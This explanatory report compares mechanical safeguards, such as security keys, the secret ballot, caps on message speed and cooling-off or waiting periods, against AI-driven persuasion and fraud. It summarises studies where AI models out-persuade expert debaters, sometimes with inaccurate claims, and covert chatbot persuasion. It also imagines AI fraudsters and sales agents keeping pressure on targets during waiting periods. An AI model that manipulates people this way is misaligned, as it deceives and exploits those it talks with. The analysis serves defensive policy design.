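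A voter with a phone can photograph the marked ballot in the booth and show the picture to a vote buyer. Electoral officials can ban photography, but they can't watch for it closely without violating ballot secrecy. Letting voters exchange a spoiled ballot for a fresh one helps, because a photograph then doesn't prove that the voter cast the ballot in the picture.

The secret ballot has two other gaps that don't involve cameras. It is usually easier to find out whether someone voted than how they voted, so a vote buyer can pay an opponent's supporters to stay home. Chile made this harder by requiring all registered voters to vote. A landlord can also bluff. If his workers wrongly believe he will find out how they voted, they may obey him, and the secret ballot will have failed to protect them from deception.

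### Scoring both against the five conditions

| Condition | Security keys and passkeys | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism, not content | Yes. The browser compares addresses. | Yes. The voter leaves without proof, whatever the offer or threat. |
| Applies by default, with no waiver on the spot | Only if the account accepts nothing weaker. | Yes in the booth, no at home. |
| Covers every path | No. Recovery, help desks and infected devices remain. | Nearly, in a booth without cameras. Turnout stays visible. |
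| Few, visible and reviewed escape hatches | Depends on the organisation. It can list accounts that still accept passwords, but a help desk's favours are harder to trace. | Officials can count postal votes but not photographs. |
| Tolerable failure | Usually. A refused login is a nuisance, but a lost key can lock someone out for good. | Mostly. Honest voters can't prove how they voted either, even to expose a false count. |

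Both protections depend heavily on the second condition. Secrecy protects voters because it is compulsory. If voters could prove how they voted, a landlord would demand proof and take a refusal as an admission that they had voted against his wishes. Security keys likewise give the user no option to send a signature to the wrong address.

A rule with no exceptions would be impractical, though, because companies often own several domains. *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, from PPC Land, describes how the 2026 standard accommodates them. A company publishes a list of the domains that may share a passkey, and browsers check it. This is a good kind of exception because anyone can inspect the list and the user can't add a fake site to it during an attack.

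By this test, a security key removes login phishing if the account accepts no other login method and its recovery process resists persuasion. Voting in a booth on a uniform ballot comes close to removing the enforceable sale of votes. On most real accounts, and in elections with widespread postal voting, these safeguards only make the attacks rarer or more expensive.

### What is left when the transfer fails

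A security key prevents an attacker from getting a usable credential from the victim, and a secret ballot prevents a vote buyer from getting proof of how someone voted. Neither safeguard relies on people judging a message, so a more persuasive message doesn't help the attacker or the buyer. An AI system that writes perfect text messages in every language may collect more passwords than a human fraudster would, but it still won't have the security key's signature.

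Plenty of harm requires no such transfer. The finance clerk from the fake video call could log in to the company's real bank with a security key and still send the money to the fraudster. The fake page used against Cloudflare was also set up to offer victims remote-control software after they entered the code. None of the employees got that far, and Cloudflare expected its other defences to block the installation. But a security key doesn't stop people from installing a program that someone has told them to install.

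The secret ballot also hides only the vote. Baland and Robinson point out that employers can still threaten dismissal to control political activity they can see, such as demonstrations or union work.

The secret ballot does not protect voters' opinions. Someone who changed sides after weeks of conversation with a chatbot still votes alone and unobserved for the candidate it recommended, and the voting procedure cannot distinguish that vote from any other sincere vote. Some countries restrict campaigning just before a vote, which affects when voters hear a message.

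## How fast AI persuades and how long the effect lasts

People who design timing rules, such as a pause in campaigning or a hold on a payment, need to know how long persuasion takes and how long its effect lasts. AI systems need about 15 minutes of text conversation to change someone's mind. The effect on political opinions then fades over weeks and months, but more than a third of it can remain after a month. A delay of a day or two, though much longer than the conversation, would therefore end well before the effect had faded.

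### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people. Individual results varied widely, and some of the models were as old as GPT-3.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and published their plans for each one before collecting any data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. The median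 conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift beyond that group's.

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 pp, more than any group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
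| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI models were more persuasive than the debaters, despite the debaters' experience and preparation, and more persuasive than every other group of people. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24–34% after talking with people from the various groups. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were. They could also win a top prize of £1,000.

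The fourth experiment tested whether AI's advantage in changing opinions extends to raising money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After talking for a median of 10 minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pp of the bonus and the AI model raised them by 21.3 pp, a lead of 14.7 pp. The result shows that a short conversation can lead people to give money immediately, as well as change their opinions, though the sum was small and the donation harmed nobody.

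Participants had little defence against false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract the factual claims from the conversations and check them by web search. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

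### Persuasion needs the target's attention

These participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI system has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. With some of them, the chatbot quietly argued for eight weeks against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

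After eight weeks, the stealth campaign had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ). A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved a different group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the survey had been a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

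Part of the reason is that 40% of the stealth group never encountered an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Users who got the stealth version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

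So the 13-percentage-point effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues shows what AI can do once someone is paying attention to an argument, and most attempts at mass persuasion never get that attention. But a fraudster who has the finance clerk on the phone already has the clerk's full attention, and needs to succeed only once.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

In one attempt to close the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters for about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which could have been chance. The AI remained 4.1 pp ahead.

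The other attempt limited the AI models to roughly the debaters' message length and pace. In the first experiment, debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds a message, while the models had written 294 words a message and started replying in under a second. With the limits, the models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds a message.

At the slower speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), so any remaining lead is probably small. The slower AI held people's attention just as well, with 6.4 exchanges per conversation compared with 6.5 at full speed, but it delivered less material, making about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

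The number of claims a persuader makes seems to matter a great deal. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. When the AI slowed down, participants' ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned, which fits the same explanation.

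*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a link between claims and persuasion, in a study of 76,977 British participants, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 percentage point. The instruction to concentrate on facts also made some models less truthful. Under it, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

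The throttling experiment is the best evidence so far that a purely mechanical limit, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a message is fair, can weaken AI persuasion. At full speed, the models' effect in this experiment was nearly 14 percentage points, and the restrictions removed 4.2 points, or about 30% of it. The slower AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

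### Capping the length and speed of messages

A safeguard based on this experiment could limit how many words an AI system may send at once and how soon it may reply. Software can count words and seconds, so the rule would meet the first of the five conditions, that a safeguard work by mechanism and not content, but it does poorly on most of the others.

Such limits would greatly inconvenience ordinary users. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a contract or write a program needs far more than 55 words. At 92 seconds a reply, six exchanges would mean more than nine minutes of waiting. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people complete short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots, including one that gave only one sentence per reply and one that hid its answer again after 15 seconds. All six made the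 tasks slower and more laborious than an ordinary chatbot did, although participants also felt that the text was more their own. Chen and Gero had considered longer waits but dropped them because a lockout in the middle of a conversation might feel like a punishment.

Shorter delays would be easier to bear, but they might make the AI more convincing. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people worked with a chatbot that began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People used it in much the same way at every speed, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Many participants took a pause to mean that the AI was thinking. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), by contrast,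 slower replies made animated characters seem less competent and people less willing to talk to them again. People may tolerate a pause from a tool that helps them write but expect a quick answer from a character they are chatting with. In either case, a delay of a few seconds is no substitute for the combined limits that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

Participants also rated the AI slowed by those limits 7.5 percentage points more human-like than the fast one. A rule that forces AI systems to write at human pace would therefore remove one of the clues people might use to recognise them.

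Enforcement is the larger problem. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can build in a limit, but telling the model to be brief isn't reliable. The models in the throttling experiment often wrote more or less than the target length, so the researchers adjusted the instructions every day to match the debaters' average. For example, if half the planned conversations had averaged 61 words a message, the researchers would have had to ask for 41 in the other half to reach their target of 51. A hard limit in the software would be more reliable, but it might cut messages off mid-sentence.

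Criminals and propagandists can avoid such companies. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra training made a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B and run it on a laptop, where no developer can slow it down.

Limits on messaging services may be more promising. A service could limit how fast any account writes to a stranger, without having to work out whether the account belongs to a person. People who type their own messages would hardly notice a limit set at human typing speed. Persuaders could still get around it by sending a link or a long document, or by moving to another service. Someone with a thousand accounts could also hold a thousand conversations at the permitted pace, each about as persuasive as one with an expert debater.

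Some manipulation would fit under the limit anyway. The stealth chatbot's remarks about basic income were about as short as the throttled messages. The clerk's caller talks at ordinary speed and needs only a few sentences to frighten the clerk. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down AI models that were instructed to persuade with information, so we can't tell from their result how much a cap would weaken an appeal to fear.

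A cap on length and speed would thus weaken one kind of persuasion, mainly on services whose owners cooperate, but it wouldn't remove any class of manipulation.

### What remains after weeks and months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments to a follow-up survey. In the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, a median of 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, no longer distinguishable from zero. AI persuasion faded no faster than human persuasion and, if anything, kept a larger share of its original effect. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked with AI were about as likely to take part as those who had talked with humans, so selective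 dropout is an unlikely explanation.

The people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, but the charity still had the money from the first. Persuasion can therefore have permanent consequences even if its effect on the target fades completely, provided the target acts on it at once.

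In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect on opinions remained one month after conversations with GPT-4o, which typically lasted about nine minutes.

A simple calculation turns these figures into something a rule-maker could use. Suppose that the effect decays exponentially, which means that it loses the same fraction of its remaining strength every day. If *h* is the half-life, the number of days in which half the effect disappears, the share left after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). Taking 39%, the middle of the one-month range, gives

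0.39 = 0.5^(30/*h*), so *h* = 30 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.39 ≈ 22 days.

With a half-life of 22 days, 97% of the effect would remain after one day and 64% after two weeks. After 300 days, only about 0.001 percentage points of the original 12.9 would remain. But the follow-up found an effect of 1.9 percentage points, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval was 0.4.

No single exponential curve passes near both the one-month and ten-month figures. A curve that leaves 15% of the effect after 300 days has a half-life of about 109 days, so it would leave 83% after a month, more than twice what the 2025 experiments found.

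A power curve, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly, comes closer. One simple version, with (1 + *t*)^(−0.274) of the effect left after *t* days, also passes through 39% at one month.

| Time since the conversation | Exponential, 22-day half-life | Exponential, 109-day half-life | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 99% | 83% |
| 7 days | 80% | 96% | 57% |
| 14 days | 64% | 91% | 48% |
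| 30 days | 39% | 83% | 39% |
| 300 days | less than 0.01% | 15% | 21% |

The power curve's 21% is higher than the observed 15%, but it is within the follow-up's uncertainty range of about 3% to 26%. This comparison is rough because it joins two sets of experiments that used different models and issues, and two points can't establish the shape of a curve. Still, it gives good reason to doubt the 22-day half-life as a guide to the first few days, which matter most for a short delay. After one day, the effect has fallen by 3% on the exponential curve and by 17% on the power curve.

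### The first hours and days

Research on political advertising has examined those first days in more detail. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) combined records of television advertising with a survey that interviewed different Americans every day during the 2000 presidential campaign. This made it possible to compare people interviewed just after a burst of advertising with people interviewed some days after one. The study estimated that the half-life of an advertisement's effect was about four days in that campaign, and only one or two days in the 2006 elections for governor and Congress.

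Their data on the presidential race also fit a power curve, or a similar curve with a steep start, slightly better than an exponential one. The choice of curve matters a lot in practice, because the exponential curve gave a half-life of 11 days and the power curve gave one of 2 days. For the 2006 elections, where almost none of the effect lasted beyond five days, an exponential curve fit slightly better.

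An experiment in the 2006 Texas governor's race found similarly rapid decay. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly (2012), Gerber and colleagues report that a week of heavy advertising, enough for the average household to see about ten ads, raised Rick Perry's share of the vote by 4.73 percentage points. A week later, the effect was about zero (−0.17 points).

Hill and colleagues explain the steep early drop in the effect by two ways of forming an opinion. Some people judge an argument as they hear it and remember their conclusion, which can outlast their memory of the argument. Others form an opinion only when asked, from whatever comes to mind. A recent advertisement comes to mind easily, but their opinion changes back as the memory of it fades. In a population with both kinds of people, the effect drops quickly at first and then fades slowly.

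A 14-minute argument about policy probably makes more people think than an advertisement does, so its effect may last longer. Durability also depends on the content. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock found that across 18 experiments about half the effect remained after 10 days, and that the effects of new information lasted longer than those of messages that only emphasised one side of an issue. AI models that persuade with dozens of factual claims use the more durable method.

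The effects of some AI conversations have faded little over two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked with models that favoured either moral duties or good outcomes. Two weeks later, people's shift towards duties had shrunk but remained, and their shift towards outcomes hadn't changed detectably. Each group had only about 60 people. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a conversation designed to make them more aware of the limits of their knowledge had the same effect after 14 days as it had immediately. That conversation encouraged reflection instead of arguing for a conclusion, so the result may not apply to manipulation.

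None of these AI studies measured the same people's opinions a few hours after the conversation or the next day. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studied manipulative conversations with 1,035 people, measured beliefs only immediately afterwards. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure, among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. It was 0.059 among people with such an opening in the seven days before the survey. This would fit a steep early decline in the effect, but people who talk about economics the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, and the researchers caution against reading the comparison as cause and effect.

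In another part of their study, with a longer follow-up, a chatbot instructed to present social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 (60%) remained three weeks later. If the decay was exponential, the half-life was about 29 days, reasonably close to the 22 days calculated above.

Even influence without argument can last for more than a week. Anchoring is the tendency to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number, even an arbitrary one. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025), random numbers still influenced people's estimates of recession risk and of how much households give to charity nearly nine days later, though much more weakly.

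If opinions changed by AI fade as in the table, a person convinced on Monday will still be mostly convinced on Tuesday, and about half or more of the effect may remain after two weeks, the length of some legal waiting periods. Advertising effects fade faster but can also last overnight. To work, a mandatory delay has to do more than let the belief wear off, for instance by giving the person time to hear from someone else.

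### Urgency is different from belief

The clerk in the video call believes the caller and is also frightened and in a hurry. By the next morning, the clerk may still believe the whole story but be calm enough to ring the director and check.

Urgency combines emotional arousal with a belief about time. A clerk who is told that a deal will collapse within the hour may have a racing pulse and a narrow focus, and also believes that the payment can't wait. If the bank holds the payment until tomorrow, the deadline passes even if the clerk hasn't calmed down, and the original reason for haste is gone. The caller then has to invent an extension, and repeated extensions may make the clerk suspicious.

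Some evidence suggests that moods affect decisions only briefly. Hill and colleagues describe a study by Healy, Malhotra and Mo, which found that incumbents gained about 1 percentage point of the vote when a local college football team won on the weekend before an election. Earlier wins made no difference. The most likely explanation is that a win puts people in a good mood, which influences their vote only while it lasts. However, the finding is about cheerful voters and may not apply to frightened employees. It also indicates that the effect lasts for days, but doesn't show what happens in the first few hours.

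One small experiment suggests the opposite. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, gave 120 people a mixture of neutral and manipulative AI responses and measured their reactions immediately, after 24 hours and after a week. After a week, on the researchers' persistence scale from 0 to 1, responses that used fear, scarcity or time pressure scored 0.57, appeals to authority scored 0.61 and neutral responses scored 0.32.

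If fear and time pressure worked only while people felt them, the first score should have dropped to the neutral level. But the scale comes from a mathematical model of how people recover from influence, and it doesn't separate emotion from trust or compliance. Participants may have calmed down within minutes but kept trusting the advice they received while anxious. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how long arousal lasts, but it suggests that beliefs formed under pressure can persist after the pressure ends.

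An hour's delay may well be enough to calm someone after a single frightening call, but these studies neither confirm nor rule that out. They are much stronger evidence that the person will still believe the caller's story an hour later. A short delay is therefore most likely to help when the target would have doubted the story given time to think. It will do less for a victim of pig-butchering fraud, whose trust has grown over months and who may feel no panic.

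Persuasion can also fade more slowly when the persuader keeps sending messages. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people saw either one political message or three spread over several days or weeks. A week after the messages, 32% of the effect remained among those who saw one and 83% among those who saw three. The extra messages didn't make the initial effect larger, and the difference in how much remained had disappeared by eight weeks.

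A fraudster can keep a target persuaded during a waiting period by calling every morning to reassure them, and an AI system can do this with thousands of targets at very little cost. The caller can also set new deadlines and answer doubts that came up overnight. If the persuader can stay in contact, a longer delay may give them more time to persuade.

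## Waiting periods and rights of withdrawal

A waiting period requires a person who has decided to act to wait, then choose again before going ahead. A right of withdrawal lets a person undo an act within a set time afterwards. People call both of them cooling-off periods, and both allow time for second thoughts, but an act subject to a right of withdrawal stands if the person does nothing, whereas one subject to a waiting period doesn't happen.

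### When the buyer does nothing

Suppose a salesman visits a man at home on Monday and talks him into buying a $450 set of pans. By Wednesday the man regrets it, but he is busy and a little embarrassed, so he does nothing.

| Day | Three-day waiting period | Three-day right of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The man says yes, but there is no contract yet. | The man signs, and the contract is binding unless he cancels by Thursday night. |
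| Wednesday | He regrets it and does nothing. | He regrets it and does nothing. |
| Friday | There is no sale. | The sale stands. |

Inertia, the tendency to leave things as they are, protects him in the first case and costs him $450 in the second.

A waiting period can block purchases that people want, because some buyers never get around to confirming them. Suppose 100 people agree to buy a set of pans, 20 of them regret it within a few days, and only half of the people who want to send in a form ever do. Under a right of withdrawal, 10 of the 20 cancel and the other 10 are stuck with their pans. Under a waiting period that requires buyers to confirm by form, none of the 20 end up with the pans, but 40 of the other 80 never confirm and don't get pans they wanted. Waiting periods are therefore better suited to rare, serious acts than to everyday shopping.

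Some delays look like waiting periods but work like rights of withdrawal. If a payment goes out automatically after 24 hours unless the customer objects, a customer who does nothing loses the money. A delay protects people who do nothing only if the action requires a new decision from them when the delay ends.

American lawmakers considered both designs. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes a 1970 model law under which a doorstep buyer would have owed nothing unless they confirmed the purchase in writing. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before taking a security interest in someone's home. House and Senate negotiators changed this to a right to cancel within three days afterwards, without giving a reason in their report.

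### The American and European rules

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has had a cooling-off rule since 1974. According to the legal website FindLaw, the federal rules cover door-to-door sales of more than $25 and sales at places such as trade shows. The buyer can cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale, and the seller must provide a cancellation form. Buyers can waive this right in an emergency, but only if they contacted the seller first and write and sign a statement by hand that describes the emergency and gives up the right to cancel. The handwriting requirement makes it hard for a seller to hide a waiver among other papers.

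The rule's supporters wanted to protect people from high-pressure selling. They told the FTC that a shopper can walk out of a store, but a person at home has to ask the seller, a guest, to leave. Senator Frank Moss argued that high-pressure tactics would lose their purpose if a purchase also had to make sense to the buyer after reflection.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive usually gives people who buy online, by phone or on the doorstep 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The period runs from delivery for goods, so buyers can inspect them, and from the day of the contract for services. If the seller fails to tell the buyer about the right, the period can run up to 12 months longer. Member states may allow 30 days for contracts made during unsolicited home visits. Exceptions include made-to-measure goods and hotel bookings for fixed dates.

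Since 19 June 2026, a 2023 amendment to EU law has required businesses that sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function there, in practice a button, for as long as the right of withdrawal lasts. The consumer identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal with a second click, and the business must then send a receipt with the date and time. The button makes withdrawing easier and spares the consumer from having to get past a salesperson or a persuasive chatbot, but the contract still stands if the consumer does nothing.

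### How rarely people cancel

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Among these, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported a cancellation rate of 10% or more.

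A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC found a similar pattern. None of those who had bought something covered by the rule had used it to cancel, although 80% said they had learned of the right before agreeing to buy.

Cancellation rates may have been low because buyers were happy, as most in the 1981 survey were. Sellers may also have started offering better deals because they feared cancellations, as Sovern suggested in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024). In his earlier article, he had found it implausible that such rare cancellations would deter dishonest sellers. But a rule that deterred them perfectly would also leave few buyers with a reason to cancel, so a low cancellation rate can't show whether a rule deters them. Several state officials told the FTC that complaints fell sharply after their states adopted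 such laws, though this evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Figures from Michigan, which already had a cooling-off law, suggest inertia or ignorance. Of 68 people who complained to the state's consumer council about doorstep sales, only seven had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. Some of the others may have discovered the problem too late. In the 1981 survey, 82% of buyers received their goods only after the three days had passed.

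People seem more likely to cancel when they know they can. Among the businesses that gave only written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned the right aloud. One business that did not mention the right aloud explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation." The businesses chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

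A right of withdrawal may work better when a reminder asks people to decide again. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, reports that people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% did respond, but only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. That contact makes a right of withdrawal more like a waiting period.

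A right of withdrawal can even help a persuader make the sale. "You can always cancel" makes signing feel safe, and Sovern cites research showing that people overestimate how likely they are to follow through. In his survey, 31% of the sellers who answered the question thought the right made customers more willing to buy. An AI agent selling pans could use the same line on Monday and, when the customer wavers on Wednesday, suggest trying them for one more day.

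A right of withdrawal is also worthless if the seller has disappeared. One witness told the FTC that he tried to cancel a magazine subscription and found that the company's office did not exist. Fraudsters who move money on within minutes won't honour a cancellation form, so only a safeguard that applies before payment can stop them.

### Handgun waiting periods

The best evidence that waiting can prevent a harmful act comes from American gun laws. Many states have at some time made buyers wait, typically two to seven days, to receive a handgun after buying it. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) collected every change to these laws from 1970 to 2014 and compared how gun deaths changed in states that adopted a waiting period with how they changed elsewhere. This difference-in-differences method removes the effects of lasting differences between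 states and of national trends that affect all states equally. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and background checks.

Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 deaths a year in an average state. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, which suggests that would-be killers did not simply switch weapons.

States may adopt waiting periods in response to something else that affects violence, so Luca and colleagues also studied a change imposed by federal law. From February 1994 to November 1998, the Brady Act required a five-day wait, and 19 states had a waiting period only because of it. The estimate from these years was again a 17% reduction in gun homicides. It depends partly on how states are classified, since some states subject to the act already had waiting periods. The researchers classified 16 states differently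 from an earlier study of the same law.

The results for suicide are weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7–11% in the main analysis and by 6% in the Brady years, but the effect over the full period was not robust when the researchers allowed each state to have its own long-term trend. Some of their estimates suggest that some people switched to other methods.

The 17% is a share of all gun homicides, including those committed with guns owned for years, which no waiting period could affect. It therefore doesn't show what share of killings with newly bought guns the laws prevented. The study also can't distinguish between the possible mechanisms: anger may fade during the wait, the opportunity may pass, or people with a temporary motive may decide not to buy a gun at all.

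A furious man waiting for a handgun usually has nobody contacting him every day to keep him furious. Applying these findings to manipulation means assuming that the manipulator also leaves the target alone during the waiting period.

### What people do with the time

Experiments show more directly how waiting affects a decision. In *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022), 122 people recruited online had to count the zeros in large tables of digits, which took about a minute per table. They could do up to 40 tables in the first of two work periods or put some off until the second, which usually meant doing more in total. At the steepest rate, putting off all 40 tables meant doing 60 later.

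Participants saw the same options, but some chose immediately and others had to wait an hour. Those who waited assigned about 35 tables to the first period, compared with 30 among those who chose immediately. They put all the work first in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for the other group.

A third group waited an hour before seeing the options and then chose right away. They chose much like the people who hadn't waited at all. So waiting helped only when people knew what they were going to decide. A waiting period for contracts should therefore start only once the buyer has the full terms.

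The researchers repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and communication. The wait still increased early work by 14%, so people's own reflection was enough to produce the effect. The wait did not make people more careful in general, since those who had waited did no better on trick questions they had not seen before.

In a third study, 258 customers of a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, received a coupon worth one bag of flour, plus another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Of those who could redeem it at once, 25% took the single bag on the first possible day, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day first. Part of this gap may arise simply because customers who could redeem at once were already in the shop, while the others had to come back.

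A negotiation experiment had mixed results. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) had 1,250 people play a game in which a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split or keep 8 and offer 2. Many people reject the unequal offer out of anger, even though it costs them money. A day after deciding, each responder received an email with an unexpected chance to change the decision.

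| Rejections of the 8:2 offer | At once | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit worth €1 in cash | 40 of 94 (42.6%) | 37 of 94 (39.4%) |
| Each unit worth one ticket for €500 prizes | 31 of 112 (27.7%) | 23 of 112 (20.5%) |

In the cash version, the day's delay made no noticeable difference. In the lottery version, where a unit had the same expected value but could bring a large prize, the fall in rejections was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.029). A two-sided test, which also allows for a rise, gives about 0.06. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes feel high. That may be right, but the difference between a fall of 7 percentage points in the lottery version and 3 in the cash version could be due to chance.

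The researchers call the delay a cooling-off period, but it worked like a right of withdrawal because the first decision stood unless the responder changed it. About 93% of the people who had received the unequal offer followed the link and decided again, far more than the share of consumers who ever cancel a contract. A direct question by email can evidently overcome inertia, but most people gave the same answer again.

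### Four reasons a delay might help

The argument for delay depends on four premises, and an AI system that can keep talking to the person during the wait weakens each of them to a different degree.

Waiting periods assume that the impulse fades, and the handgun results fit this premise well. A persistent persuader can't keep someone in a panic for three days without a break, but doesn't need to, because pressure matters only when the person can act. The wait does defeat the original deadline, but an AI system could call on Monday to get the request started and again on Thursday, the minute the wait ends, with a new emergency.

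**The persuader loses contact.** A doorstep salesman has to leave and find other customers. In an economic analysis of European cooling-off laws quoted by Sovern, Rekaiti and Van den Bergh write that the period works if, before it ends, consumers "are no longer exposed to the aggressive sales techniques". An AI system on the customer's phone can go on using those techniques, and repeating a message can make its effect last longer. The persuader still needs the target's attention, so the extra days can help a chatbot that someone already confides in every evening much more than a stranger whose calls go unanswered.

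In the studies described above, nobody argued for the act during the wait, so they don't show whether a delay works against a persuader who stays in touch. Imas and colleagues prevented communication in their laboratory, and the proposers in the negotiation game didn't know that the responders would get a second chance.

A law could forbid sellers from contacting customers during the waiting period. Legitimate companies would mostly obey, and regulators could check their records, but criminals would ignore the ban. A company's chatbot might also still influence a customer who started the conversation.

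**Other information arrives.** A buyer can compare prices or talk to a relative, and the clerk may see the real director in person. This can happen even if the persuader stays in contact, but the persuader can then interfere. A caller might say that the acquisition is secret, or predict that the bank will raise a false alarm, so that the bank's warning seems to confirm the story. An AI system can also answer each new doubt within seconds. Useful information is most likely to reach the person if the procedure provides it, for instance by having somebody independent speak to them during the wait.

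**The person reconsiders.** Imas and colleagues show that people think about a choice they know is coming. But their participants had all the relevant facts and could work out for themselves that doing the work early meant doing less of it. The clerk can't work out by thinking harder that software generated the director's face. Reflection helps people correct mistakes in their reasoning, but it is much less useful when the information they are reasoning from is false.

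### Commitment to the first decision

People also become attached to a decision once they have made it. In an experiment cited by Sovern, researchers gave people either a mug or a candy bar at random, then offered to swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, and it can begin before delivery. People who received a coupon for one restaurant came to prefer that restaurant.

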